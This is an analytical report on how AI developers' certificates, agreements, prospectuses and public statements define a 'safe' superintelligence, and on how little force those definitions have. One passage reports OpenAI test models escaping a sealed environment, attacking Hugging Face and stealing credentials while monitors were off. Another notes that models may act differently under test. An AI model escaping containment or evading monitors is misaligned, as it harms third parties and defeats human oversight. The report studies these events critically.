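# What AI Companies' Charters Mean by "Safe" When They Promise Safe Superintelligence

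## Where AI companies write down their safety promises, and what force each document has

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) make written safety promises in their founding documents, agreements with state officials, filings for investors and websites. Some are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Others name superintelligence as their goal, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. How far people outside the company can rely on such a promise depends on the legal force of the document that contains it and on whether they could tell if the company had broken it.

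An outsider often could not tell whether an AI company had kept its safety promise. Safe Superintelligence Inc. says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that "our safety always remains ahead". The company does not explain there what an unsafe superintelligence would be, what test its product has to pass, or what it would do if the product failed. Short of a visible disaster, it is hard to think of an event that would show whether the company had kept its promise.

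Other companies have written more, and in documents that courts and regulators take seriously.

### Six kinds of document

The table puts the documents in roughly falling order of legal force.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certificate of incorporation | The founders, later the board | Board and stockholders together; in a nonprofit, usually the board alone | Stockholders; for a nonprofit, the state attorney general |
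| Contract, or undertaking to a regulator | The company and the other party | Both parties together | Either party, in court |
| Prospectus | The company, with its lawyers and banks | The company, until it sells the shares | Buyers of the shares and the securities regulator, if a statement misleads |
| Mission statement on a tax return | The nonprofit's officers | The officers, every year | The tax authority |
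| Published principles | The company | The company, at any time | Consumer-protection authorities, if they mislead; others only where a law or contract refers to them |
| Website text | The company | The company, at any time | Consumer-protection authorities, if it misleads |

A certificate of incorporation is the document filed with a state to create a corporation. Lawyers also call it a charter, but the OpenAI Charter is a different kind of document, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's corporation statute governs their certificates. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, an ordinary company need give no purpose beyond "any lawful act or activity". Founders may add more, and what they add has legal force. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 102*, a teaching text, describes the certificate as contractual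 and as a limit on what the board may do.

A certificate of incorporation limits a company only until it is amended. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, the board proposes a change and a majority of the voting stock approves it. Open Casebook points out that neither side can force an amendment on the other. A nonstock corporation has no stockholders, so a majority of its governing body can amend the certificate alone unless the certificate gives members a vote. OpenAI's founders chose this form when they filed its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015). Even the purpose clause can change. Willison (2026) quotes two versions of Anthropic's, one from 2021 about the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" and a later one about humanity's long-term benefit.

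A company can also bind itself by contract. Until 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm ran under an operating agreement that put the company's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and a law professor, quoted the clause when it asked state officials to preserve the arrangement. The arrangement was replaced partly by an undertaking to a regulator. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return. The San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing. In that respect it is harder to undo than a certificate, because OpenAI's directors and stockholders cannot end it by vote. But the terms apply only to the two parties,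 so a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken them may be able to do little more than urge the attorney general to act.

When a company first offers shares to the public, it must describe its business and risks in a prospectus. The cover of the prospectus in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), which allowed the sale to go ahead but was not a finding that Anthropic's statements about safety were true.

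Buyers of shares can sue if a prospectus misleads them about something material, but stating an ideal in one does not necessarily commit the company to it. Google's 2004 prospectus included its motto "Don't Be Evil", which was not binding, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote at that length about dangers to investors but said little about dangers to everybody else. That focus is normal for a prospectus, which is written for investors, so it is a poor place to look for a definition of safety that would protect the public.

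Nonprofits in the United States describe their mission every year on Form 990, a return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury, but nobody votes on the wording. The IRS can consult it when judging whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) reports one change to this wording. Such a change does not amend the certificate of incorporation, which requires the formal procedure and a filing with the state. The two documents can therefore differ, and the certificate governs disputes over what directors may do. The tax return is better evidence of how a company currently likes to describe itself.

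Published principles have even less legal force, though outside commitments and laws can strengthen them. OpenAI pledges in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. In 2025 OpenAI promised California that its new for-profit company would publish the Charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission, which gives the attorney general some basis for holding the company to them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) nonetheless argues that the pledge does not legally bind the for-profit company, because OpenAI left it out of that company's certificate. OpenAI also risks penalties under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, if it breaks its own Frontier Governance Framework, a policy document it published in May 2026, as Not For Private Gain (2026) notes.

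Text on a website has the least legal force. A company can change it at any time, and consumer-protection law applies only if the text is misleading. That law usually doesn't cover a company's vague praise of its own product, which lawyers call puffery, because a reasonable person wouldn't rely on it. Anthropic states its mission at the foot of its web pages in nearly the same words as in its certificate, but the words are binding only in the certificate.

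### Whom directors serve

When keeping a written promise costs money, whether a company keeps it depends a lot on whom its directors have to serve. Their fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty and care, requires them to serve different interests under the three legal forms covered here.

A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors must advance its purpose. OpenAI and the California Attorney General agreed that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe duties to the nonprofit itself, its mission and its public beneficiaries. A charity's beneficiaries can rarely go to court, so the state's attorney general represents them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

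The directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, according to Gadinis, they would have violated their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public square. Directors of an ordinary AI company could expect the same difficulty if they distrusted a buyer's attitude to safety.

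Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm use a third legal form, the public benefit corporation (PBC). Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines it as a for-profit company that is also intended to produce a public benefit and to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner". Its certificate must identify at least one specific public benefit. The section defines such a benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of negative effects, on some category of people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such. A company could name the development of safe AI as its benefit and comply without explaining the word "safe".

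Section 365 sets out the directors' duty. They must run the company in a way that balances three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the specific public benefit in the certificate

The interests that directors must balance are listed without weights, so a board could usually favor profit over safety, or the reverse, and still claim to have balanced them. Courts have little room to disagree, because a director meets the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has a stake in the public benefit, so someone whom an unsafe system might injure has no claim on them under this section. Only stockholders with large enough holdings may sue over the balance.

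The reporting rule in section 366 comes closest to requiring a company to define "safe". At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of its success. For a company that promised safety, these reports could in principle lead to a published standard for measuring it. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, the company doesn't have to publish the report, and outside certification is optional unless the certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it. OpenAI has promised California a fully public report every year.

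A PBC director elected by a nonprofit must balance the same three interests as one elected by investors, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in its May 2025 letter. A company that wants safety to outrank profit must write that into its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI did so in October 2025 for "safety and security issues," on which its PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The ordinary balancing duty still applies to other decisions. It is unclear which decisions the exception covers. It includes those made by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board that oversees safety, but this doesn't specify which subjects count. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security issues" as of September 2026.

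### Five senses of "safe"

Part of the trouble is that companies and officials use "safe" and its relatives for at least five different things.

- No catastrophe and no loss of control. The fear is of harm on a very large scale, or of a system that people can no longer stop or correct.
- A system that does what its makers intend. Researchers call this alignment. An aligned system can still be catastrophic if its makers intend something terrible, and a misaligned one may do nothing worse than ignore an instruction.
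- No harmful content and no harm to users. OpenAI's promise to California to keep mitigating "risks to teens and others" belongs mainly here.
- Careful conduct by the developer. Anthropic's legal purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", describes how a company behaves. A company might behave responsibly and still build something dangerous.
- Protection from theft and attack. Companies usually call this security. It covers break-ins to their computers and theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere.

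An incident in the summer of 2026 was relevant to nearly all of these documents. OpenAI was testing models in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models got out through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Drawing on OpenAI's disclosures, Not For Private Gain reports that about 700 AI agents took part, copied private code and stole credentials, and that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible.

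Whether OpenAI had been "safe" depends on what the word means. The models plainly did not do what their makers intended, and security failed at both companies. Critics have a strong point about the care the developer took, because OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests in question. Whether control was lost is more debatable. OpenAI spoke of a potential loss-of-control "warning shot", which suggests a near miss, and no catastrophe followed. Harmful content was not involved. A company that had promised only "safety" could judge itself by the sense in which it had done best.

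### Five questions to ask of a definition

An operational definition is one that people can apply without asking its author what it means. For a safety promise, the definition has to answer five questions. The European Union's legal limit for lead in drinking water answers all five.

| Question | Lead in drinking water |
| --- | --- |
| Which harm? | Lead poisoning, above all damage to children's developing brains |
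| What measure? | Micrograms of lead per litre of water from a consumer's tap |
| What threshold? | 10, falling to 5 by January 2036 |
| Who decides? | Legislators set the number; laboratories and national authorities test against it |
| What follows? | The authorities must have the cause investigated and see that someone puts it right |

Doctors know of no harmless level of lead, so the legal limit for drinking water is an amount legislators were prepared to tolerate, and they have since lowered it. A householder with a laboratory result can still tell whether the water meets that limit. AI companies could likewise make checkable commitments before anyone has worked out what a safe superintelligence would be. This would be harder because there is no agreed unit for loss of control, whereas chemists have measured lead for generations.

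Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) makes the safety decisions and can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. But the agreement contains little about the harm to be prevented beyond the phrase "safety and security" and a mention of teenagers, and it sets no measure or threshold of its own. The SSC can stop a release even when "the applicable risk thresholds" would allow it, but those thresholds are in OpenAI's separate safety policies, which the company writes and revises itself.

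## What Safe Superintelligence Inc., Microsoft, Meta and xAI say they mean

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has written much less about safety than OpenAI has. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, about seven months after he took part in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. When Sutskever left OpenAI that May, five weeks before he announced the competing company, he wrote in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

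### SSI's promise

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) treats safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve "in tandem". Its promise that safety will "always" stay ahead is strong, because it would be broken if capabilities led for even a month. But safety can be ahead only if there is a way to compare it with capabilities. SSI has not published a rule for doing so, such as training no model above a given level of ability until its control methods have passed a stated test on a weaker model.

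In a September 2024 interview, Sutskever compared SSI's research to climbing a mountain and said that everything known about AI would change at the top. "At that point, the most important superintelligence safety work will take place," he said, according to The Star's *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024). If the most important safety work starts then, it is hard to see how safety could have stayed ahead of capabilities until that point. Perhaps he meant only that each stage needs its own safety work and the last stage needs the most. SSI has not clarified this.

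Sutskever's best-known explanation is a comparison with nuclear power. GZERO Media quotes him as saying that by safe, the company means "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". Trust and safety teams at internet companies deal with abusive posts and other harmful content. So Sutskever was talking about catastrophe, and a chatbot that insulted its users might still be safe in his sense. In an earlier interview, transcribed and annotated in *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, he compared controlling a superintelligent system to preventing a reactor meltdown.

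CTech's *Why AI innovator Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to prioritize safety* gives more of what Sutskever told Bloomberg when he announced the company. He said that a safe superintelligence, at the most basic level, must not harm humanity on a large scale. He added that it could also be a force for good, perhaps guided by values such as freedom and democracy. He wanted engineering breakthroughs that would build safety into the system, instead of protections around it while it runs.

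Reactor designers make a similar distinction. In the water-cooled reactors common in the United States, the chain reaction weakens by itself if the water boils away, whereas an emergency pump helps only if it starts when needed. In the Chernobyl reactor, boiling could strengthen the reaction. Physicists can calculate and measure this effect before a reactor runs at full power. Nobody has yet demonstrated a comparable property in a neural network, and Sutskever didn't tell Bloomberg what one would look like. He also didn't define "on a large scale", which plainly covers human extinction, though it is less clear whether it covers a collapsed banking system or a rigged election.

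### What is public about the company

SSI describes itself as an American company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Gleanmark's *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, an entry in a trademark directory, lists it as a corporation, which leaves open whether it is also a public benefit corporation (PBC). SSI has not published its certificate of incorporation, though anyone could order a copy from the state because certificates are public records. The company has never pointed to a clause in its certificate that puts safety ahead of profit.

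More is known about SSI's funding. SSI announced in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion. By July 2025 it had raised over $3 billion and investors valued it at $32 billion, according to CTech. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, invested in July 2026. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that neither company disclosed the amount. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion. These figures are rough, since the earlier $3 billion and Nvidia's $5 billion add up to more than $7 billion.

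SSI claims on its website that its business model insulates safety from "short-term commercial pressures". Whether that is true depends less on how much its investors have put in than on whether they can replace directors, force a sale or demand their money back if they lose patience. SSI has not published its terms with investors. Nor has it announced a limit on their profits like the one OpenAI's for-profit arm used to have. The size of OpenAI's cap was not transparent either, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Globes reports, without naming its sources, that some of SSI's investors are pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product.

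Sutskever appears to largely control SSI. Gross left on June 29, 2025. In a message to staff and investors, reproduced in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever announced that he was now chief executive, that Levy was president, and that the technical team would still report to him. He also turned away would-be buyers, saying that the company was "focused on seeing our work through". Meta had reportedly tried to buy SSI earlier that year. SSI has not named its full board or explained how votes are divided. If Sutskever holds most of the votes, the company will stay independent only as long as he wants it to, though its independence might outlast him if the certificate protects the mission.

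SSI has published no safety policy, and the law may not require one. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. SSI had no revenue in July 2026, according to Dina. A lab that sells nothing until it has built a superintelligence could therefore build one without ever having to publish a framework. Lawmakers presumably chose a revenue test to spare small companies, but the test may also exempt SSI, which is small only in sales and staff.

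At least one outsider has seen some of SSI's research. NVIDIA (2026) announced in a joint release with SSI that it had invested after getting "rare access" to the work, which the two companies described as a route to "powerful and robustly aligned" AI. The companies didn't say whether Nvidia had examined any evidence about safety. Nvidia is also poorly placed to inspect SSI independently, because it is both an investor in the company and its supplier.

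### Changes of plan

In 2024 Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would do nothing else before it had a safe superintelligence. In November 2025 the technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, and Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said that staying out of the market spared the company a "rat race" and its trade-offs. But he also said that superintelligence might take a long time, and that the public needs to see powerful AI working because essays about it don't persuade people. He now gave more weight to releasing AI incrementally and in advance, he said, and this might affect SSI's plans.

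He also described a less finished product than the founding statement suggests. He told Patel that a superintelligence might start out like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. Deployment would include a period of trial and error. That makes "safe" harder to apply, because the system would keep changing after its pre-release tests.

Patel pressed him on what such a system should care about. Sutskever suggested "sentient life", partly because he expects the AI to be sentient itself and thinks that concern for all sentient beings may be easier to build than concern for humans alone. Patel objected that AIs would eventually make up most sentient beings, so an AI with that goal might give humans little weight. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems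 but wasn't sure how to impose one. He warned that if a sufficiently powerful system pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly, people might dislike the results. His candid answers suggest that, 17 months after promising a safe superintelligence, he was still working out what one would be.

In July 2026 SSI announced that its research was now "worth scaling" and that Nvidia's money would let it multiply its computing power tenfold within 12 months. In late August Globes reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, had predicted the company would launch its first language model within days. There seem to have been no reports of a launch by early December. The same article attributes to SSI a method that lets a model update its weights while it reads, and cites unnamed experts who think this could make the model safer. This evidence is weak, though the method would fit what Sutskever told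 Patel about learning on the job.

### Taking the nuclear comparison literally

Nuclear regulators have put numbers on what they mean by safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, published its *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* in 1986. The general aim was that a power plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life and health. The NRC then gave the aim two numerical forms:

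- For someone living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

About one American in 2,000 died in an accident each year at the time, so the first limit comes to roughly one death per 2 million people a year. Officials were deciding how much danger to accept, as with lead in drinking water.

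Everyone on Earth would be exposed to the risk from a superintelligence, much as people living near a reactor are exposed to the risk of an accident. If SSI adopted the NRC's first limit, the chance of its system killing everyone would have to stay below one in 2 million a year, or about one in 20,000 over a century. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that advances in AI would end in human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent, a thousand times the century figure. These answers were educated guesses about AI in general. Still, a company that invites comparison with nuclear safety should be able to say what level of risk it is aiming for.

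Regulators can't check a risk of one in 2 million by counting deaths, so they also track an event that comes earlier in the chain. Core damage happens when a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down or melt. In 1990 the NRC endorsed a benchmark of about one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. For a fleet about the size of America's, over the 40 years of a reactor's first licence, the sum is:

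100 reactors × 40 years = 4,000 reactor-years

4,000 reactor-years × 1/10,000 = 0.4 expected accidents

If accidents are independent, a fleet that exactly meets the benchmark has a 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent, chance of at least one core-damage accident. Such an accident need not harm the public. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the containment building kept most of the radioactivity inside. In 1986 the NRC proposed a much stricter guideline for large releases of radioactivity, less than one per million reactor-years. At that limit, the expected number of large releases over the same 4,000 reactor-years is 0.004.

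Read literally, "safe like nuclear safety" is a promise to keep a specific kind of accident below a stated frequency. This is weaker than a promise that a system will always be safe, but far more useful because others can check the calculations.

Engineers don't wait 10,000 years to find out whether a reactor meets the benchmark. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each happens, and multiply by the chance that each layer of protection fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside electricity once in 20 years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody restores power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, the frequency is:

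1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 500,000 per year

If whatever stops one generator always stops the other, the second adds no protection:

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000 per year

This sequence alone would then use up the whole benchmark. Emergency generators can fail together in practice, as most of them did at Fukushima in 2011 when the tsunami flooded them.

Most of the inputs to this calculation, including the accident history, have no counterpart for superintelligence. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for nearly 15,000 reactor-years, and five had suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 3,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American benchmark. Engineers can use this record to debate what went wrong, but superintelligence has no operating record. Present-day models have had incidents, including the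 escape of OpenAI's test models in 2026, but it is unclear how far these predict the behaviour of a much more capable system. Patel raised a related objection with Sutskever, arguing that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that even a direct route to superintelligence would end in a gradual release. Such a release would produce a record, but only after the system existed.

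Failure rates for components are missing too. Plant operators regularly start their emergency generators and record how often they fail. An AI company can also test its layers of protection, such as by counting how many dangerous actions a monitoring program misses. But a capable model, unlike a generator, may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The layers may also share a weakness. If a company uses one copy of a model to watch another, both may have the same blind spot, just as one flood can disable two generators in the same basement.

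A nuclear operator also needs a licence from an outside regulator. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Largely because of that conflict, Congress split the agency and made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the regulator. In 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. No American agency has a comparable power to license a superintelligence before anyone builds it, and SSI has not named an outside body whose approval it would wait for, so under present arrangements it would judge its own product. Even a willing regulator would struggle to license a system that keeps learning, because reactor operators need permission for significant design changes, whereas this system would change itself.

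SSI could still borrow the method. In place of core damage, it could pick an early warning event, such as a model getting out of a sealed test environment or copying its own weights, and publish how often that happens. Outsiders could then see whether the count was rising, though they still would not know the chance of catastrophe.

### Microsoft's "humanist" and Meta's "personal" superintelligence

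Microsoft tries to make superintelligence safe by limiting what it builds. A revised agreement with OpenAI allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own from October 2025. The next month Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a superintelligence team in the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He defined the goal as very advanced AI that will "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally". He said it would usually specialise in particular fields and be "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits", in contrast to an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy.

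Suleyman comes closer than Sutskever to describing something an outsider could look for, because autonomy and breadth are features of a system. A reviewer could ask how long it runs without human approval, what it has permission to do and whether it can alter its own training. But Suleyman gave no figures for any of these, and saying that systems tend towards specialisation doesn't limit how general they can be. He did give figures for medical diagnosis, one of his main examples, but they measure ability rather than safety. He reported that a Microsoft system solved about 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases and doctors about 20 percent.

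Suleyman asked how anyone could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might run away from human control. Unlike most statements of this kind, this one names a real consequence, but he didn't say what evidence would trigger it or who at Microsoft would decide. Microsoft is an ordinary corporation, and his essay and interview don't change its directors' duties.

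Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, worries instead about who will control superintelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short open letter of July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted everyone to have one of their own, to help them pursue their goals, create things and be better friends. He contrasted this with the aims of others in the industry, whom he did not name, who he said want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. By "personal" he meant that individuals would control the technology. He did not define superintelligence or explain how anyone would recognise it.

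Zuckerberg's open letter has two sentences about safety. He expected "novel safety concerns", which he didn't list, and promised that Meta would be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it made open source. The promise to be careful about open source was a noticeable change, since a year earlier, in another open letter, he had argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. It is a meaningful commitment because a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them, but he gave no test for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

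The letter has a reasonable safety argument behind it, which is that if millions of people each have a powerful system, it is harder for any single company or government to use one to dominate the rest. But a system that faithfully serves its user will also serve a user who wants to hurt people, unless the company limits what it will do, and those limits restore some of the central control that Zuckerberg dislikes. Sutskever discussed much the same arrangement with Patel. He thought it would be good if it could last indefinitely, but he worried that the AI would earn its owner's money and advocate for the owner's interests in politics. People might keep formal control of such a system while doing very little themselves.

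Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so in practice he decides what the letter requires and can replace it with another.

### xAI's mission and its change of legal form

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the universe". The mission does not mention safety, but Musk argued at the launch that pursuing it was a way to make AI safe. He reasoned that a maximally curious AI would want to preserve humanity because people make the universe more interesting. He also thought it dangerous to train an AI to say things it does not believe.

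Musk's argument from honesty is stronger than his argument from curiosity, which is weak. A system that deceives its makers is harder to correct, and researchers can at least partly test for deception. But biologists find mice interesting and experiment on them for that reason. An AI might want humans around without caring whether they are free or well, and it might reasonably conclude that a few thousand are enough to study. Musk's argument also covers only extinction. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and the company apologised for its "horrific behavior". It is hard to say whether that was a failure by the standard of understanding the universe.

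xAI incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC, which gave it a legal commitment beyond its mission statement. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 9, 2024, without announcing it. According to CNBC, one of Musk's lawyers still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing a year after the change. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its charitable mission.

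The practical loss may have been small, because a benefit corporation's duties are loose and few people can enforce them. It is more striking that xAI dropped the commitment so easily and that hardly anyone seems to have noticed for over a year. Unlike most of what these companies promise, the legal form is public record, so an outsider could have checked it at any time.

Musk merged xAI with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired the merged company in February 2026. SpaceX's announcement of the deal described the joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". By July 2026, the AI safety newsletter *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) was calling Grok's developer "SpaceXAI". SpaceX is an ordinary corporation registered in Texas, and its directors oversee rockets and a satellite network as well as AI.

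SpaceX's prospectus cannot restore what xAI gave up. An accurate warning in the prospectus that the company's AI might cause harm would protect SpaceX from legal claims by its investors, but it would not oblige the directors to prevent the harm or to give any weight to the interests of people who own no shares.

### Google DeepMind inside an ordinary corporation

Google DeepMind defines its terms more carefully than its legal form would suggest. It belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation with no public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. DeepMind's stated mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", is however as vague as any of the other companies' missions.

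Yet Google DeepMind's researchers have published some of the clearest definitions in the industry. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, ranks AI by how it performs against skilled adults. A "virtuoso" system matches at least 99 percent of them, and an artificial superintelligence outperforms all of them across a wide range of tasks. People can argue about which tasks to include, but researchers could test this definition.

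DeepMind also divides up the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, distinguishes four sources of severe harm:

- misuse, where a person deliberately uses the AI to do damage
- misalignment, where the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intentions
- mistakes, where the AI causes harm without realising it
- structural risks, where harm comes out of the interaction of many people and systems and no single one is at fault

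Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave structural risks largely to others, since one developer can do little about them alone. Readers therefore know which dangers their plan is meant to address, whereas SSI has not specified which dangers it means to address. Sutskever's comparison to nuclear safety doesn't settle the question. A reactor operator has to guard against sabotage as well as faulty equipment, but SSI has not explained whether a superintelligence that obeyed a murderous owner would count as safe.

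But these are research papers, and Google has not promised to follow them. It has also withdrawn a published pledge before. In 2018 it listed AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the list. Because the pledge was specific, everyone could see when Google dropped it. Google would not have needed to delete a vaguer pledge, so companies have a reason to stay vague besides the technical difficulty of defining safety.

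### The five questions, company by company

Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds for particular dangers such as help with biological weapons. The table covers only what each company has said about its larger goal, whether that is superintelligence, AGI or understanding the universe.

| Company | Which harm? | What measure? | What threshold? | Who decides? | What follows? |
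| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSI | Large-scale harm to humanity | None published | Safety "always" ahead, with no scale | SSI; no outside body named | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Loss of human control | None for safety | "Within limits", with no figures | Microsoft | Development stops, according to Suleyman |
| Meta | "Novel safety concerns", not listed | None | None | In practice, Zuckerberg | More care about open-source releases |
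| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Human extinction, in Musk's argument from curiosity | None | None | SpaceX | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks | Comparison with skilled adults, for ability only | None for safety | Google | Not stated for superintelligence as such |

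## How OpenAI's wording on safety changed from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI has restated its purpose more often than SSI, Microsoft, Meta or xAI, so readers can compare how it uses the word "safe" from one text to the next. Sometimes producing safe AI is OpenAI's goal. Sometimes safety is a means to a wider goal, such as benefiting humanity. It can also be a condition, so that a benefit counts only if OpenAI delivers it safely. A condition would protect the public best because it would rule out unsafe ways of delivering the benefit, but OpenAI has seldom used the word that way.

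| Text | Operative words | Role of "safe" | Sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's certificate, 2015 | Technology that "will benefit the public" | Absent | None |
| Tax returns for 2016 to 2020 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Goal | Not specified |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI" | Means | Catastrophe or alignment; elsewhere careful conduct |
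| For-profit arm's operating agreement, replaced in 2025 | "safe artificial general intelligence is developed" | Goal | Not specified |
| Tax return for 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Goal | Not specified; "responsibly" adds careful conduct |
| Tax returns for 2022 and 2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Condition | Not specified |
| Tax return for 2024 | AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Absent | None |
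| Nonprofit's certificate, as amended by April 2025 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Absent from the main clause; a means in Delaware's summary | Careful conduct, in that summary |
| OpenAI Group PBC's certificate, October 2025 | The same mission, with a separate rule for "safety and security issues" | Decides when the separate rule applies | Security, and whatever "safety" covers |
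| Five principles, April 2026 | "we also need to make safe systems" | Means | Probably catastrophe and harm to users |

### The founding papers and the Charter

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on December 8, 2015, mentions neither safety nor AGI. It gives the organisation's purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It says the technology would benefit the public and that the organisation would try to make it open source "when applicable".

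In its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which an officer signed under penalty of perjury, OpenAI told California's registry of charities that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". The certificate in the same file did not mention safety.

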